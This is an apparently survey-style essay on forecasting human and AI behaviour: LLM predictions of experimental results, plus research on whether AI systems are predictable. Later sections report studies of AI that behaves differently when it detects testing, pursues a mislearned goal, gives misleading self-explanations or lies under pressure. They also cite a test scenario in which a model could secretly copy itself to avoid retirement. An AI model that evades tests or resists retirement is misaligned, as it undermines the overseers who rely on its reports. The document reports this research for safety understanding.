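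The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that were meant to contain the reported effect 80% of the time, and for five of the six models she tested, they did so between 75% and 83% of the time. Errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider, so a government could use the ranges to decide which programmes most need a trial.

A model might have done well because the results were in its training data. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier. The models recalled results from some of those papers but reported recalling none from the papers she kept. Even after she removed the papers whose results each model had forecast most accurately, up to about half of the papers, the forecasts for the rest were still better than guessing the average.

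The selection of questions is harder to dismiss. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions from the registered plans made it into her main sample. Most of the others did not match a unique result in the paper, and she could not convert some results into standard deviations. She had also favoured studies with detailed plans, and models tended to forecast better when the plan was longer, so they might be less accurate for a programme described in a paragraph.

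The plans also make it hard to call these forecasts free of theory. Economists often state in a plan what they expect to find and how large an effect they designed the study to detect. A model given the plan can use the economists' understanding of causes, as well as anything it has learned from accounts of earlier experiments.

### Human forecasters

People also find it hard to forecast the results of experiments. Psychiatrists, for example, misjudged how Milgram's participants would behave. In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a megastudy that tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Outside forecasters, some of them professionals in public health and behavioural science, could not predict which programmes would work best.

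That may have been an unusually hard case. Stefano DellaVigna and Vivalt reviewed 100 projects for which researchers had collected forecasts on a public website. They found that people overestimated effects, as the LLMs did in the survey experiments, but that the average forecast was a fairly good guide to the result. Academics were only slightly more accurate than other people, and expertise in the field did not help. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. The LLMs in Vivalt's study had a clear advantage here because their stated uncertainty was informative.

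Ashokkumar and co-authors compared human forecasters with an LLM on the same experiments and reported in a 2024 draft that the LLM did at least as well. Vivalt did not ask economists to forecast the effects in her sample, so we don't know whether they would have beaten GPT-6 Astra, although it already had some of the economists' knowledge from their registered plans.

### What a match with known results proves

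Organisations that use LLMs to simulate the public often can't check the effects they forecast, because nobody has run the experiment, so they check whether the simulated answers look like those of real people. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) argue that this is the wrong test.

Suppose average support for a policy is 50 points, and a message raises it to 52. One simulation predicts 50 both with and without the message, so it is at most 2 points off but misses the effect entirely. Another predicts 40 without the message and 42 with it, which gets the effect exactly right even though both predictions are 10 points off.

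Li and Ji examined how often this matters using an experiment that had tested 11 messages and exercises about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which meant working through a tedious task to have trees planted. Li and Ji had three LLMs simulate each participant, and compared the LLMs' predictions with those of two kinds of regression fitted to real participants' answers.

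The LLMs simulated answers nearly as accurately as the regressions predicted them, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But the LLMs' errors in forecasting effects were about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the LLMs' accuracy in simulating answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with their accuracy in forecasting effects.

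When the researchers showed the LLMs examples of how similar people had answered, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in forecasting action rose from 8 points to 44.

Action was the hardest outcome to forecast. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini, so the model overstated the link between the two. When the researchers rewrote messages to argue the opposite, the model's forecasts for belief generally moved in the right direction, but its forecasts for action followed no consistent pattern.

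Reproducing an experiment's known effect is better evidence for a simulation than reproducing people's answers, but the model may have read about the result, which is why Vivalt used only new papers. Success in one country also may not carry over to another, so a company that had checked its simulation against an experiment in Canada would still have reason to doubt its forecasts for Kenya. In Li and Ji's study, differences between countries accounted for 12% to 16% of the variation in errors in the simulated effects, but less than 2% of the variation in how realistic the answers were.

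The three LLMs that Li and Ji used were small and already old by 2026, so newer models may make smaller errors. But the example of the two simulations applies to any model, however good.

### How much theory helped

Li and Ji also told the LLMs to reason using value-belief-norm theory, which holds that people's values shape their beliefs about the environment, and that these beliefs can make them feel obliged to act. The errors in the effects fell in eight of the nine combinations, and the overall error fell from about 9 points to between 5 and 6. But the theory also exaggerated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation between belief and action rose to 0.75, even further from the real 0.11. Friedman would have expected this kind of result, in which the forecasts improve but the simulated people become less realistic in one respect.

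Theory was most useful where researchers had few data or could identify what had changed. BEAST helped models that had only a few hundred problems to learn from. For online choices, a simple theory of careless answering closed most of the gap between a network trained on laboratory data and one trained on online data. But a theory can be too narrow. The specialised slot-machine model failed when a third machine was added to the game, while Centaur, which was trained on many kinds of experiment, did not.

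Forecasts made without an explicit theory therefore held up under more changes than people who put explanation first would expect. They worked for new participants, new stories and, with the help of detailed plans, new experiments. In most of these cases the models had learned from something similar. When they haven't, they can behave unlike people, as Centaur did with its superhuman memory and its response to the order to choose J. Lucas's objection remains largely untested, because a short experiment can't show how people will behave once they have come to expect a permanent policy.

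## Whether AI systems could be predicted as people are

Questions about predicting people also arise for AI systems, because even the companies that build LLMs only partly understand how they work. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has argued that people can rely on such systems anyway. Whiting (2024), in *Davos 2024*, quotes him as saying that he can't look into someone's brain to see why they think as they do, but can ask for their reasons and judge whether these sound sensible. He expected AI systems to explain themselves in the same way. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Thompson asks whether OpenAI's limited understanding is a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman answers that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, yet others know he can follow rules.

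In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and colleagues make a similar point about regulation. They worry that critics expect too much transparency from automated decisions because the critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

The comparison shows that behaviour can be predictable even when the workings behind it are hidden. Whether a particular AI is predictable depends on what else people know about it, and they know more about AI systems than about colleagues in some ways and less in others.

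### What copying makes possible

A developer can save a model along with everything it has read so far, then rerun it from that point as often as she likes. A researcher can therefore ask an AI the same question a thousand times from the same starting point and measure the noise ceiling directly. Nobody can do this with a person, who would remember the first attempt.

A researcher can also change one word of a question to an AI system and see whether the answer changes. This is an intervention, so it shows the word's effect. She can test thousands of copies in thousands of situations in an afternoon, including emergencies that would be cruel or dangerous to stage for people.

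These methods work best when the researcher has a copy of the model. Someone who uses it over the internet may not know when the company running it has changed it or added hidden instructions.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers defend the comparison in an article for Warwick Business School but also set out its limits. We can't see how other people's minds work, so we ask for their reasons, pose "what if" questions and notice contradictions. Chater and Myers recommend treating AI systems the same way. They add that we trust people partly because we share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body, which lets us expect a stranger to have roughly familiar goals and beliefs. Altman himself told Thompson that he tries to think of AI as an "alien intelligence". If AI is alien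 in that way, we lose one of the reasons for trusting it as we trust a colleague.

An AI's account of its reasoning may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. Chater and Myers reply that people often make up reasons for their own choices without knowing it. They think human explanations are useful because others test them over time. But they concede that a system could pass every such test and still be deceiving us.

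In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested whether people find AI harder to predict than other people. They had 119 students play a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The students then watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landings by an AI and by a human pilot, and guessed whether each would succeed. The researchers had adjusted the game so that the AI and people performed equally well. But people usually steadied the ship above the flags and came down, while the AI tended to land outside them and slide in.

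The students were right 66% to 70% of the time about the human pilot and 54% to 62% about the AI, depending on how the landing ended and whether they knew who was flying. The gap was much the same when they didn't know, so it probably came from the AI's unfamiliar style rather than from being told it was an AI. The students did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. They got no feedback between guesses, and with enough of it they might have learned the AI's habits.

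Knowledge of how an AI behaves can also go out of date faster than knowledge of a colleague, who changes slowly. A company may replace a model with a new version within months, and the old version's behaviour is only partial evidence of how the new one will behave.

Tests raise a further difficulty if an AI can recognise them. Suppose a driver keeps to the speed limit only near cameras. Police who look only at camera records can't tell him from a driver who always keeps to it, however many records they have. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that if an AI's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, the results of a finite set of tests may fit both a safe AI and one that behaves differently outside the tests. People also behave better when someone is watching, but a colleague has usually left a long record outside formal tests. Developers can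 build such a record for an AI by monitoring its ordinary use, but only once people are using it.

### One error in many copies

Averaging makes people easier to predict as a group, but it may not do the same for AI systems. If clerks in 100 offices receive the same form, and each has an independent 5% chance of misreading it, about five will misread it, and the chance that 20 or more will is less than one in a million. If the offices instead use one AI model with the same 5% chance, and its copies all read the form the same way, there is a 5% chance that all 100 will misread it. Each office is equally predictable in both cases, but the total number of misreadings is much harder to predict with the AI.

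*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising this worry about institutions that share a model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects the problem to spread, because few organisations can afford to build the most advanced models and many AI agents will probably run on a small number of similar ones.

Using models from several companies may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different LLMs tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied AI traders in a simulated market, finds that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. When the traders received misleading information, prices strayed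 five to seven times as far as they did with random errors alone. This effect could be larger or smaller in real markets.

Identical copies of an AI system give a forecaster one advantage, because an error that a tester finds in one copy is present in all of them.

### Predicting that a chess program will win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI much smarter than people would probably be disastrous, think some things about it would be easy to predict. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they give the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than they are. They could easily predict that it would beat them, but not how, because predicting its moves would require playing as well as it does. Similarly, they write, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier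 it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

We can be more confident that a much stronger chess player will win than about which moves they will play, because nobody can see all the consequences of the rules of chess. When such a player makes a surprising move, we should infer that it has consequences we missed, not that the player has blundered.

Besides Stockfish's skill, the forecast requires a clearly weaker opponent, since nobody could be as sure of the result if two copies played each other. The forecaster must also know Stockfish's goal. If someone had reprogrammed it to lose as quickly as possible, the same skill would produce the opposite result. Friedman's forecaster likewise knew that the billiard player was trying to pot the balls.

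In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that we usually don't have this knowledge about modern AI. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its trainers think it wants to reach the square. When it is let loose with a pot of red paint, it starts painting the ground, because the goal it had learned was red ground. Both goals fit everything it did in the maze.

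They consider where knowledge of an AI's goal could come from. If a goal just summarises what a system tends to do, as when we say rabbits like carrots because they eat them, we can't use it to avoid predicting behaviour, because we need to know the behaviour first. If the system picked up its goal in training, we face the same problem as the robot's trainers. If engineers had written the goal directly into the system, knowing it would solve the problem, but the most promising current systems have no such goal.

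An AI's success may be unwelcome even to people who correctly predicted it. Someone playing against the chess engine Stockfish can predict that it will win, but will still lose. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares are not reassured by being able to predict that an AI will succeed.

### Whether predicting a smarter agent requires matching it

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof that nobody could predict every decision of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If someone could, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

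The weak step in the argument is the inference that anyone who can predict an AI's decisions must be as smart as the AI. Someone might predict its decisions by running a copy of it, which would let her make the same decisions without becoming any smarter. Yampolskiy could reply that running the system is not predicting it, and he cites results suggesting that nobody can learn what some programs will do without running them. Still, running a copy first can give people warning of what the original will do. But the copy must face the same circumstances as the original, and nobody can give it today a message that a customer will write next month.

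The proof also concerns only precise and consistent prediction of particular decisions. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. Yampolskiy also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that competing superintelligences would behave in some of the ways economists expect of rational agents, and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who points out that the laws of physics would rule some things out. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler rules can sometimes predict the large-scale pattern of a simulation even when each step can be known only by running it.

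Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They assume that no one can be certain how a deliberation will end before going through it. If a simple program could predict with certainty whether an AI would decide to do harm, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run the program on itself and learn its decision before deliberating. That would contradict the assumption, so no such program can exist. The argument fails if the program needs far more computing power than the AI has, much as Scriven's argument failed when Maria and the forecaster couldn't both finish their calculations.

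They accept that their argument allows probable forecasts. For example, a person can be fairly sure, without thinking about it, of not having ice cream for dinner. But they think that when the stakes are as high as human survival, a forecast needs a known margin of error, and that nobody has a reliable way to establish one for highly intelligent systems.

A related theorem, proved by Alfonseca and colleagues in 2021, shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will harm people. This does not rule out building particular programs that are reliable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no procedure can decide for every program whether it works as a calculator either, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

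### What past behaviour can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask a narrower question. If we have watched an AI in one setting, what can we say for certain about its choices in another? They make three main assumptions:

1. The AI chooses as if it had a model of what causes what, and picks the option that this model rates best.
2. Its model is right about the results of each option in the setting where it trained. They call this "grounding".
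3. We can see its choices, their results and how well each result serves its goal.

They call an AI weakly predictable in a new setting if these facts let us rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if they let us rule out all but one.

In an example based on theirs, an AI chooses between treatments A and B and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Of every 100 patients, 40 have normal blood pressure. All 40 recover if they get A, and 20 of them recover if they get B. A new hospital then gives every patient a drug that makes their blood pressure normal, and the AI knows this. Which treatment will it choose?

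A did better among patients with normal blood pressure, but those patients may have been fitter in other ways, just as the pupils who kept diaries were more motivated. The records don't show how the other 60 would respond once a drug had changed their blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about them. If it believes A would fail for all 60 and B would cure them all, it expects 40 recoveries from A and 80 from B, and chooses B. If it believes the reverse, it expects 100 from A and 20 from B. Both beliefs fit everything we have seen it do, so we can't tell which drug it will choose.

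Now suppose that 80 of every 100 patients already had normal blood pressure, and that A cured all 80 and B cured 40.

| Patients whose blood pressure was already normal | Recoveries the AI might expect from A | Recoveries it might expect from B | Can we rule out B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in 100 | 40 to 100 | 20 to 80 | No |
| 80 in 100 | 80 to 100 | 40 to 60 | Yes |

In the second row, the worst that the AI could expect from A is better than the best it could expect from B, so it will choose A whatever it believes about the other 20 patients. In general, we can rule out B if

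P(normal and recovers on A) > P(normal and recovers on B) + P(not normal)

With these cure rates, that happens once more than two-thirds of patients already have normal blood pressure. An AI's past behaviour is more useful for predicting what it will do in a new setting when that setting more closely resembles those it has already encountered.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if an AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure will be different, and not how, its past behaviour rules out none of its options, however long the record. Data on the new patients can narrow the possibilities, and so can observing the AI in several settings where someone has deliberately changed different things.

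The result also depends on knowing the AI's goal. Suppose the AI is really trying to get as many good test results as possible, and the test looks good for at least 90% of patients who recover but might look good for any number of those who don't. In the second row, A might then produce as few as 72 good results and B as many as 100, so we could no longer rule out B. The same problem arises with Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's robot.

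The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so a human doctor who satisfied its assumptions would be just as hard to predict from the records alone. We predict doctors better because we also know what medical schools teach and what people generally believe, which makes some of the possible beliefs very unlikely. A forecaster who knew as much about AI systems could also call a choice improbable, but couldn't rule it out. The theorem limits what we can be certain of from behaviour alone, and a forecast can be useful without being certain.

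### Properties worth predicting

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a field of research that would mostly predict measurable results of using AI, called "validity indicators", rather than exact outputs. These indicators include whether an answer is correct, whether an action is safe, and how much time or energy a task takes. People often use AI because they want something they couldn't have produced themselves, so predicting every word of a speech would defeat the purpose of asking for one. The person who asked for it needs to know whether it will follow the outline, avoid offensive remarks and persuade the audience.

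Predicting when an AI system will fail takes more than its average score. The paper imagines six self-driving cars that each score 62.5% overall. One gets into trouble on winding roads and another in fog, so their passengers can choose when to use them. The performance of two more depends on both conditions in a regular way. The last two fail in no obvious pattern, which makes them worse cars to own despite the identical average. The paper calls the range of conditions in which we can confidently expect a system to work its "validity envelope". A car with a known envelope can be useful even if it often fails outside it.

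Users might make these forecasts themselves, or the AI might estimate its own chance of success. A third option is to train a separate model, called an assessor, on records of where the AI succeeded and failed. An assessor needn't imitate the AI or contain an explanation of how it works, so it belongs to the tradition that puts forecasting before explanation. In one study that the paper describes, Zhou and colleagues used an assessor to decide which data-formatting tasks to give to versions of GPT-3, an early LLM. Refusing tasks with less than a 1% estimated chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised the share of correct answers from 55% across all tasks to 69% across the remaining ones.

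Predictability alone does not make a system useful, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. A simple system's errors can also be hard to predict. A program that labels every photograph "cat" is easy to understand, and anyone can foresee its output. But to predict when it will be wrong, a forecaster has to work out which photographs show cats, which was the original task.

### When failures are rare or irreversible

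An assessor learns from failures, so it is least helpful where there have been none. Suppose an AI passes 10,000 tests without causing a serious accident. If its true accident rate were 3 in 10,000, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05), so passing doesn't confidently rule out a rate that high. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 300 accidents a day. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the AI behaves the same way in both. If a single accident could be catastrophic, it isn't acceptable to wait for several so that the assessor can learn from them.

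The case for studying an AI's internal mechanisms is strongest here. Chater and Myers, who think dialogue is enough for much everyday trust, make an exception for the safety of increasingly powerful systems. Bellot and colleagues hope their theorem will encourage researchers to design or discover the models of the world that guide an AI's choices. In the first row of their medical example, 10,000 more records of the same kind wouldn't tell us which treatment the AI will choose. But researchers who looked inside the AI might find that it expects the other 60 patients to respond like the first 40 once their blood pressure is normal. We could then work out that it expects 100 recoveries from A and 50 from B, and will choose A.

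Looking inside an AI system to see how it works is difficult. Chater and Myers warn that a neural network's processing is spread across vast numbers of connections, and that mapping it may prove impractical as the only method. Researchers could also misread what they find, as Del Giudice thinks some did when they mapped the brain regions that a forecasting model relied on. But they can experiment on a copy of an AI system, which brain surgeons can't do with a person. To check a claim that part of the network holds a particular belief, they can alter that part and test whether they correctly forecast how the system's choices change.

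## What tests of current AI systems show about their predictability

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked AI models each question 30 times to see whether they made the same mistake each time. They wanted to learn how more capable systems are likely to fail. A system that has learned the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a "hot mess" fails in different ways that serve no goal.

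### Whether mistakes become more consistent

The researchers divided each model's error into bias and variance, as statisticians do, but measured the variance over repeated attempts by one trained model. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". For coding tasks, they ran automated tests on each program the model wrote and scored each test 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The table shows how to calculate error-incoherence for a single test.

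| Attempts that pass | Average squared error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Incoherence describes a model's mistakes, not how predictable the model is overall. A model that passes 90% of the time has high incoherence because its few failures are departures from what it usually does, yet anyone who predicts a pass will be right nine times in ten. A model that passes half the time is the hardest to forecast, although its incoherence is lower.

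The clearest result is that when models reasoned for longer, more of their error came from variance. Hägele and colleagues found this in tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. The questions that led to longer reasoning were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts, but accuracy was about the same. When accuracy is equal, larger variance makes the answers harder to forecast.

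Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on questions of every difficulty, and their mistakes on easy questions were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster, so the networks seem to have learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

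Averaging reduces this kind of error. When several of o4-mini's answers to a science question were averaged, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. But an AI agent can't average over repeated attempts when its first attempt can't be undone, such as permanently deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues think that people, too, usually misbehave because they are incoherent. Their evidence is a survey in which one group ranked AI models, famous people, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by incoherence. Those that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem more incoherent to the second. These rankings are only impressions, and an intelligent person may seem less coherent simply because they do more kinds of things.

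The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they think developers had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that consistent errors could come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing.

### Choices that follow from one belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that models' behaviour becomes more regular as the models improve. They asked whether an observer could infer a model's beliefs about a case from some of its answers and use them to predict the rest. In one test, nine models considered 500 patients who might have chronic kidney disease. In another, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a secret enemy among them. In a third, they forecast which of two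 conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each model gave three probability judgments and made 13 decisions about every case.

Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. Suppose a model estimates a patient's chance of kidney disease at 25%. Under one prompt, it should recommend a test if the chance is above 20%. Another prompt offers a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. A third describes missing a case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test. A consistent model will answer yes to all three. The bet gains an average of 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1, or 0.25 points.

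Smolin and Wilder treated the belief as a single number, z, between 0 and 1, and assumed that it affects each decision like this:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × log(z ÷ (1 − z))

Here p is the chance that the model answers yes. Together, a and b set the tipping point, which is the belief at which yes and no are equally likely. The value of b alone sets how sharply the choice changes around that point. If the tipping point is 20% and the model's belief is 25%, a model with a b of 3 answers yes about 70% of the time, and one with a b of 10 about 95% of the time. Stronger models were easier to predict because their choices changed more sharply.

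For highly capable models, the inferred belief predicted the remaining answers with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.9, but the R² was much lower for the least capable models. When the wording, the subject or both were new to the formula, the R² for the most capable models was still roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to accept the same choice worded differently, while the strongest models needed about the same strength of belief for both.

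Other researchers have cited such contradictions as a reason to doubt that LLMs have coherent beliefs. Smolin and Wilder reply that people contradict themselves in all the same ways, because they too are imperfect at turning vague beliefs into numbers or actions.

These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. A model that is wrong about a patient can still make decisions that fit its belief. Smolin and Wilder also studied single decisions rather than long tasks, and they tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. One of their experiments suggests why long reasoning makes answers less regular. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. An observer who has seen other answers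 based on the same reasoning can therefore usually predict the next answer better than one who has seen only answers from a separate run.

### Whether a model's explanations help an observer

Sam Altman's suggestion that people can ask an AI for its reasons works only if those reasons are informative. Researchers check this with a test called counterfactual simulatability. An observer sees a question and a model's answer, then predicts the same model's answer to a related question, both with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. The difference in accuracy shows how much the explanation helped. For example, if a model's answer is that a cheetah could outrun a car, the observer might have to predict its answer about a sports car. An explanation that compares top speeds would help, but one that only describes cheetahs as impressive would not.

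Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions and three older models, including GPT-4. Explanations helped both human and LLM observers predict the models' behavior. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker LLM observer and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. Part of the gain may have come from observers being more willing to guess. On one kind of question, the weaker LLM scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing, apparently because it could decline to answer.

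*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that classified cases from tables of facts. Every model's explanations made observers' predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the observers' wrong predictions, as would happen if accuracy rose from 70% to 80%. Weak models' explanations were less useful, but above a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not reliably more useful.

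The kind of explanation also affects how much it helps an observer predict a model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about a passage, while an LLM observer predicted their answers to other questions about it. Step-by-step reasoning that the models wrote before answering raised the observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations they wrote after answering raised it by only about 3 to 4.

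But much of the information in that reasoning was about the passage rather than the model. Reasoning by Meta's Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18. So an observer could have got about three-quarters of the benefit from a different model's reasoning.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model may give a different answer and a different explanation when it is asked the same question again, so a test based on single runs can make an explanation look better or worse than it is. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate, and the request then changes the behaviour the observer wants to predict.

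### Explanations that misled strong observers

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a harder test based mainly on real conversations. An investigator LLM looked for surprising responses from the model being tested, edited the user's prompt, and ran the model again to see what changed. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the numbers that a short piece of code could produce. When the investigator renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it.

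Observers read a conversation, with or without the model's explanation of what it had done, and predicted whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. The models' ordinary explanations helped none of the five LLM observers. The researchers then trained two models to give explanations like the investigator's. These explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, so they helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate.

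Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. Explaining how one classified a row of facts may be easier than explaining an odd mistake in an open-ended conversation. If so, explanations are less reliable for surprising behaviour, which is what people most want explained.

The researchers had more success when they trained models to predict only whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both models improved greatly on new cases and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. This was not a sign of self-knowledge, because when the researchers trained two small models on records of themselves and of each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

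They also gave observers three tools for reading a network's internal activity, but none improved the forecasts. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. For one tool, the output included the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour. The observers could read the activity but not alter it, so the result isn't evidence against experiments in which researchers change part of a network and observe the effect.

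### Asking a model what it would do

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models to predict how often they would do things such as lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer because a user disagreed. They tested three of the models both with and without written reasoning. They measured the real rates in many situations and calculated how well each kind of forecast matched the way those rates differed between situations.

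| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different LLM, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
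| The other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in behaviour, and 0.53 for about 28%. Even when shown the exact questions, a model predicted its own behaviour no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general. Its predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 compared with 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned how AI assistants tend to behave, probably from text about them, but have learned little about how their own behaviour differs.

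The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they put the rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than they did for AI agents in general. The most advanced models tested were not detectably better at predicting themselves. Training models on records of their own behaviour helped them predict it, but also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they used to behave.

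Other models' behaviour is a good guide to how a model will behave only where models are alike. For instance, they find the same school subjects hard. In one test, models played airline agents while a simulated customer pressed them to break company policy. Nearly all the measurable variation in their behaviour was specific to each model. The other models' average was useless as a forecast, and none of the 15 methods that Blandfort and Pawar tried had a correlation above 0.24. These correlations are rough because there were only seven situations to compare.

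Models' stated beliefs were very informative in Smolin and Wilder's tests, but models predicted their own behaviour badly in Blandfort and Pawar's, perhaps because the questions differed. Smolin and Wilder asked for a probability about the patient or player the model was then making decisions about. For the best models, this one answer gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate across many situations. They suggest that a network may represent its response to the current question but contain no record of how it responds in other situations.

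### What questionnaires leave out

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask an LLM what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares these tests with personality questionnaires. A psychologist can trust an extraversion questionnaire only if high scorers also behave like extraverts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want the same kind of evidence for AI safety tests, and doubt that the tests would meet this standard. They are mainly concerned with agents, which are LLMs connected to software that lets them use tools and act over many steps.

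In one example, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A real agent at that company would see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email about a model update. Nobody would point out that it had a choice, and copying itself would take a series of actions that nobody had listed for it. The model's answer to the questionnaire may therefore reveal little about what it would do as an agent in the office.

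Blandfort and Pawar cite research in which LLMs refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out when working as agents. They did no experiment of their own and call the evidence preliminary. They also mention several studies in which models' stated preferences did predict their behaviour in particular settings, so questionnaires may be useful for some purposes.

### Forecasting an agent without running it

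Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, found a way to forecast how well an agent will perform without questioning it or letting it act. They took 500 recordings of two models playing ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and calculated the probability that each of 100 LLMs assigned to each of the 10,388 recorded actions. When a fridge is closed, for example, one model might assign a higher probability to opening it and another to searching elsewhere. The researchers' map places models with similar probabilities near each other. One way to forecast a model's success rate is to average the rates of its neighbours.

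The researchers left out one model at a time and forecast its success from the other 99. The table compares forecasts based on the map with forecasts based only on the model's size. The ranges cover three ways of using the map, one of which also uses size.

| Tasks | Correlation using size | Correlation using the map |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| TextWorld (another text game) | 0.71 | 0.76 to 0.78 |
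| BFCL (using software tools) | 0.48 | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| MiniWoB++ (using web pages) | 0.64 | 0.28 to 0.63 |

The best method for ALFWorld had a typical error of 9 percentage points. The map helped less elsewhere, and on web pages it was no better than knowing a model's size. The method is purely predictive, and its accuracy depended on the new tasks resembling those in the recordings.

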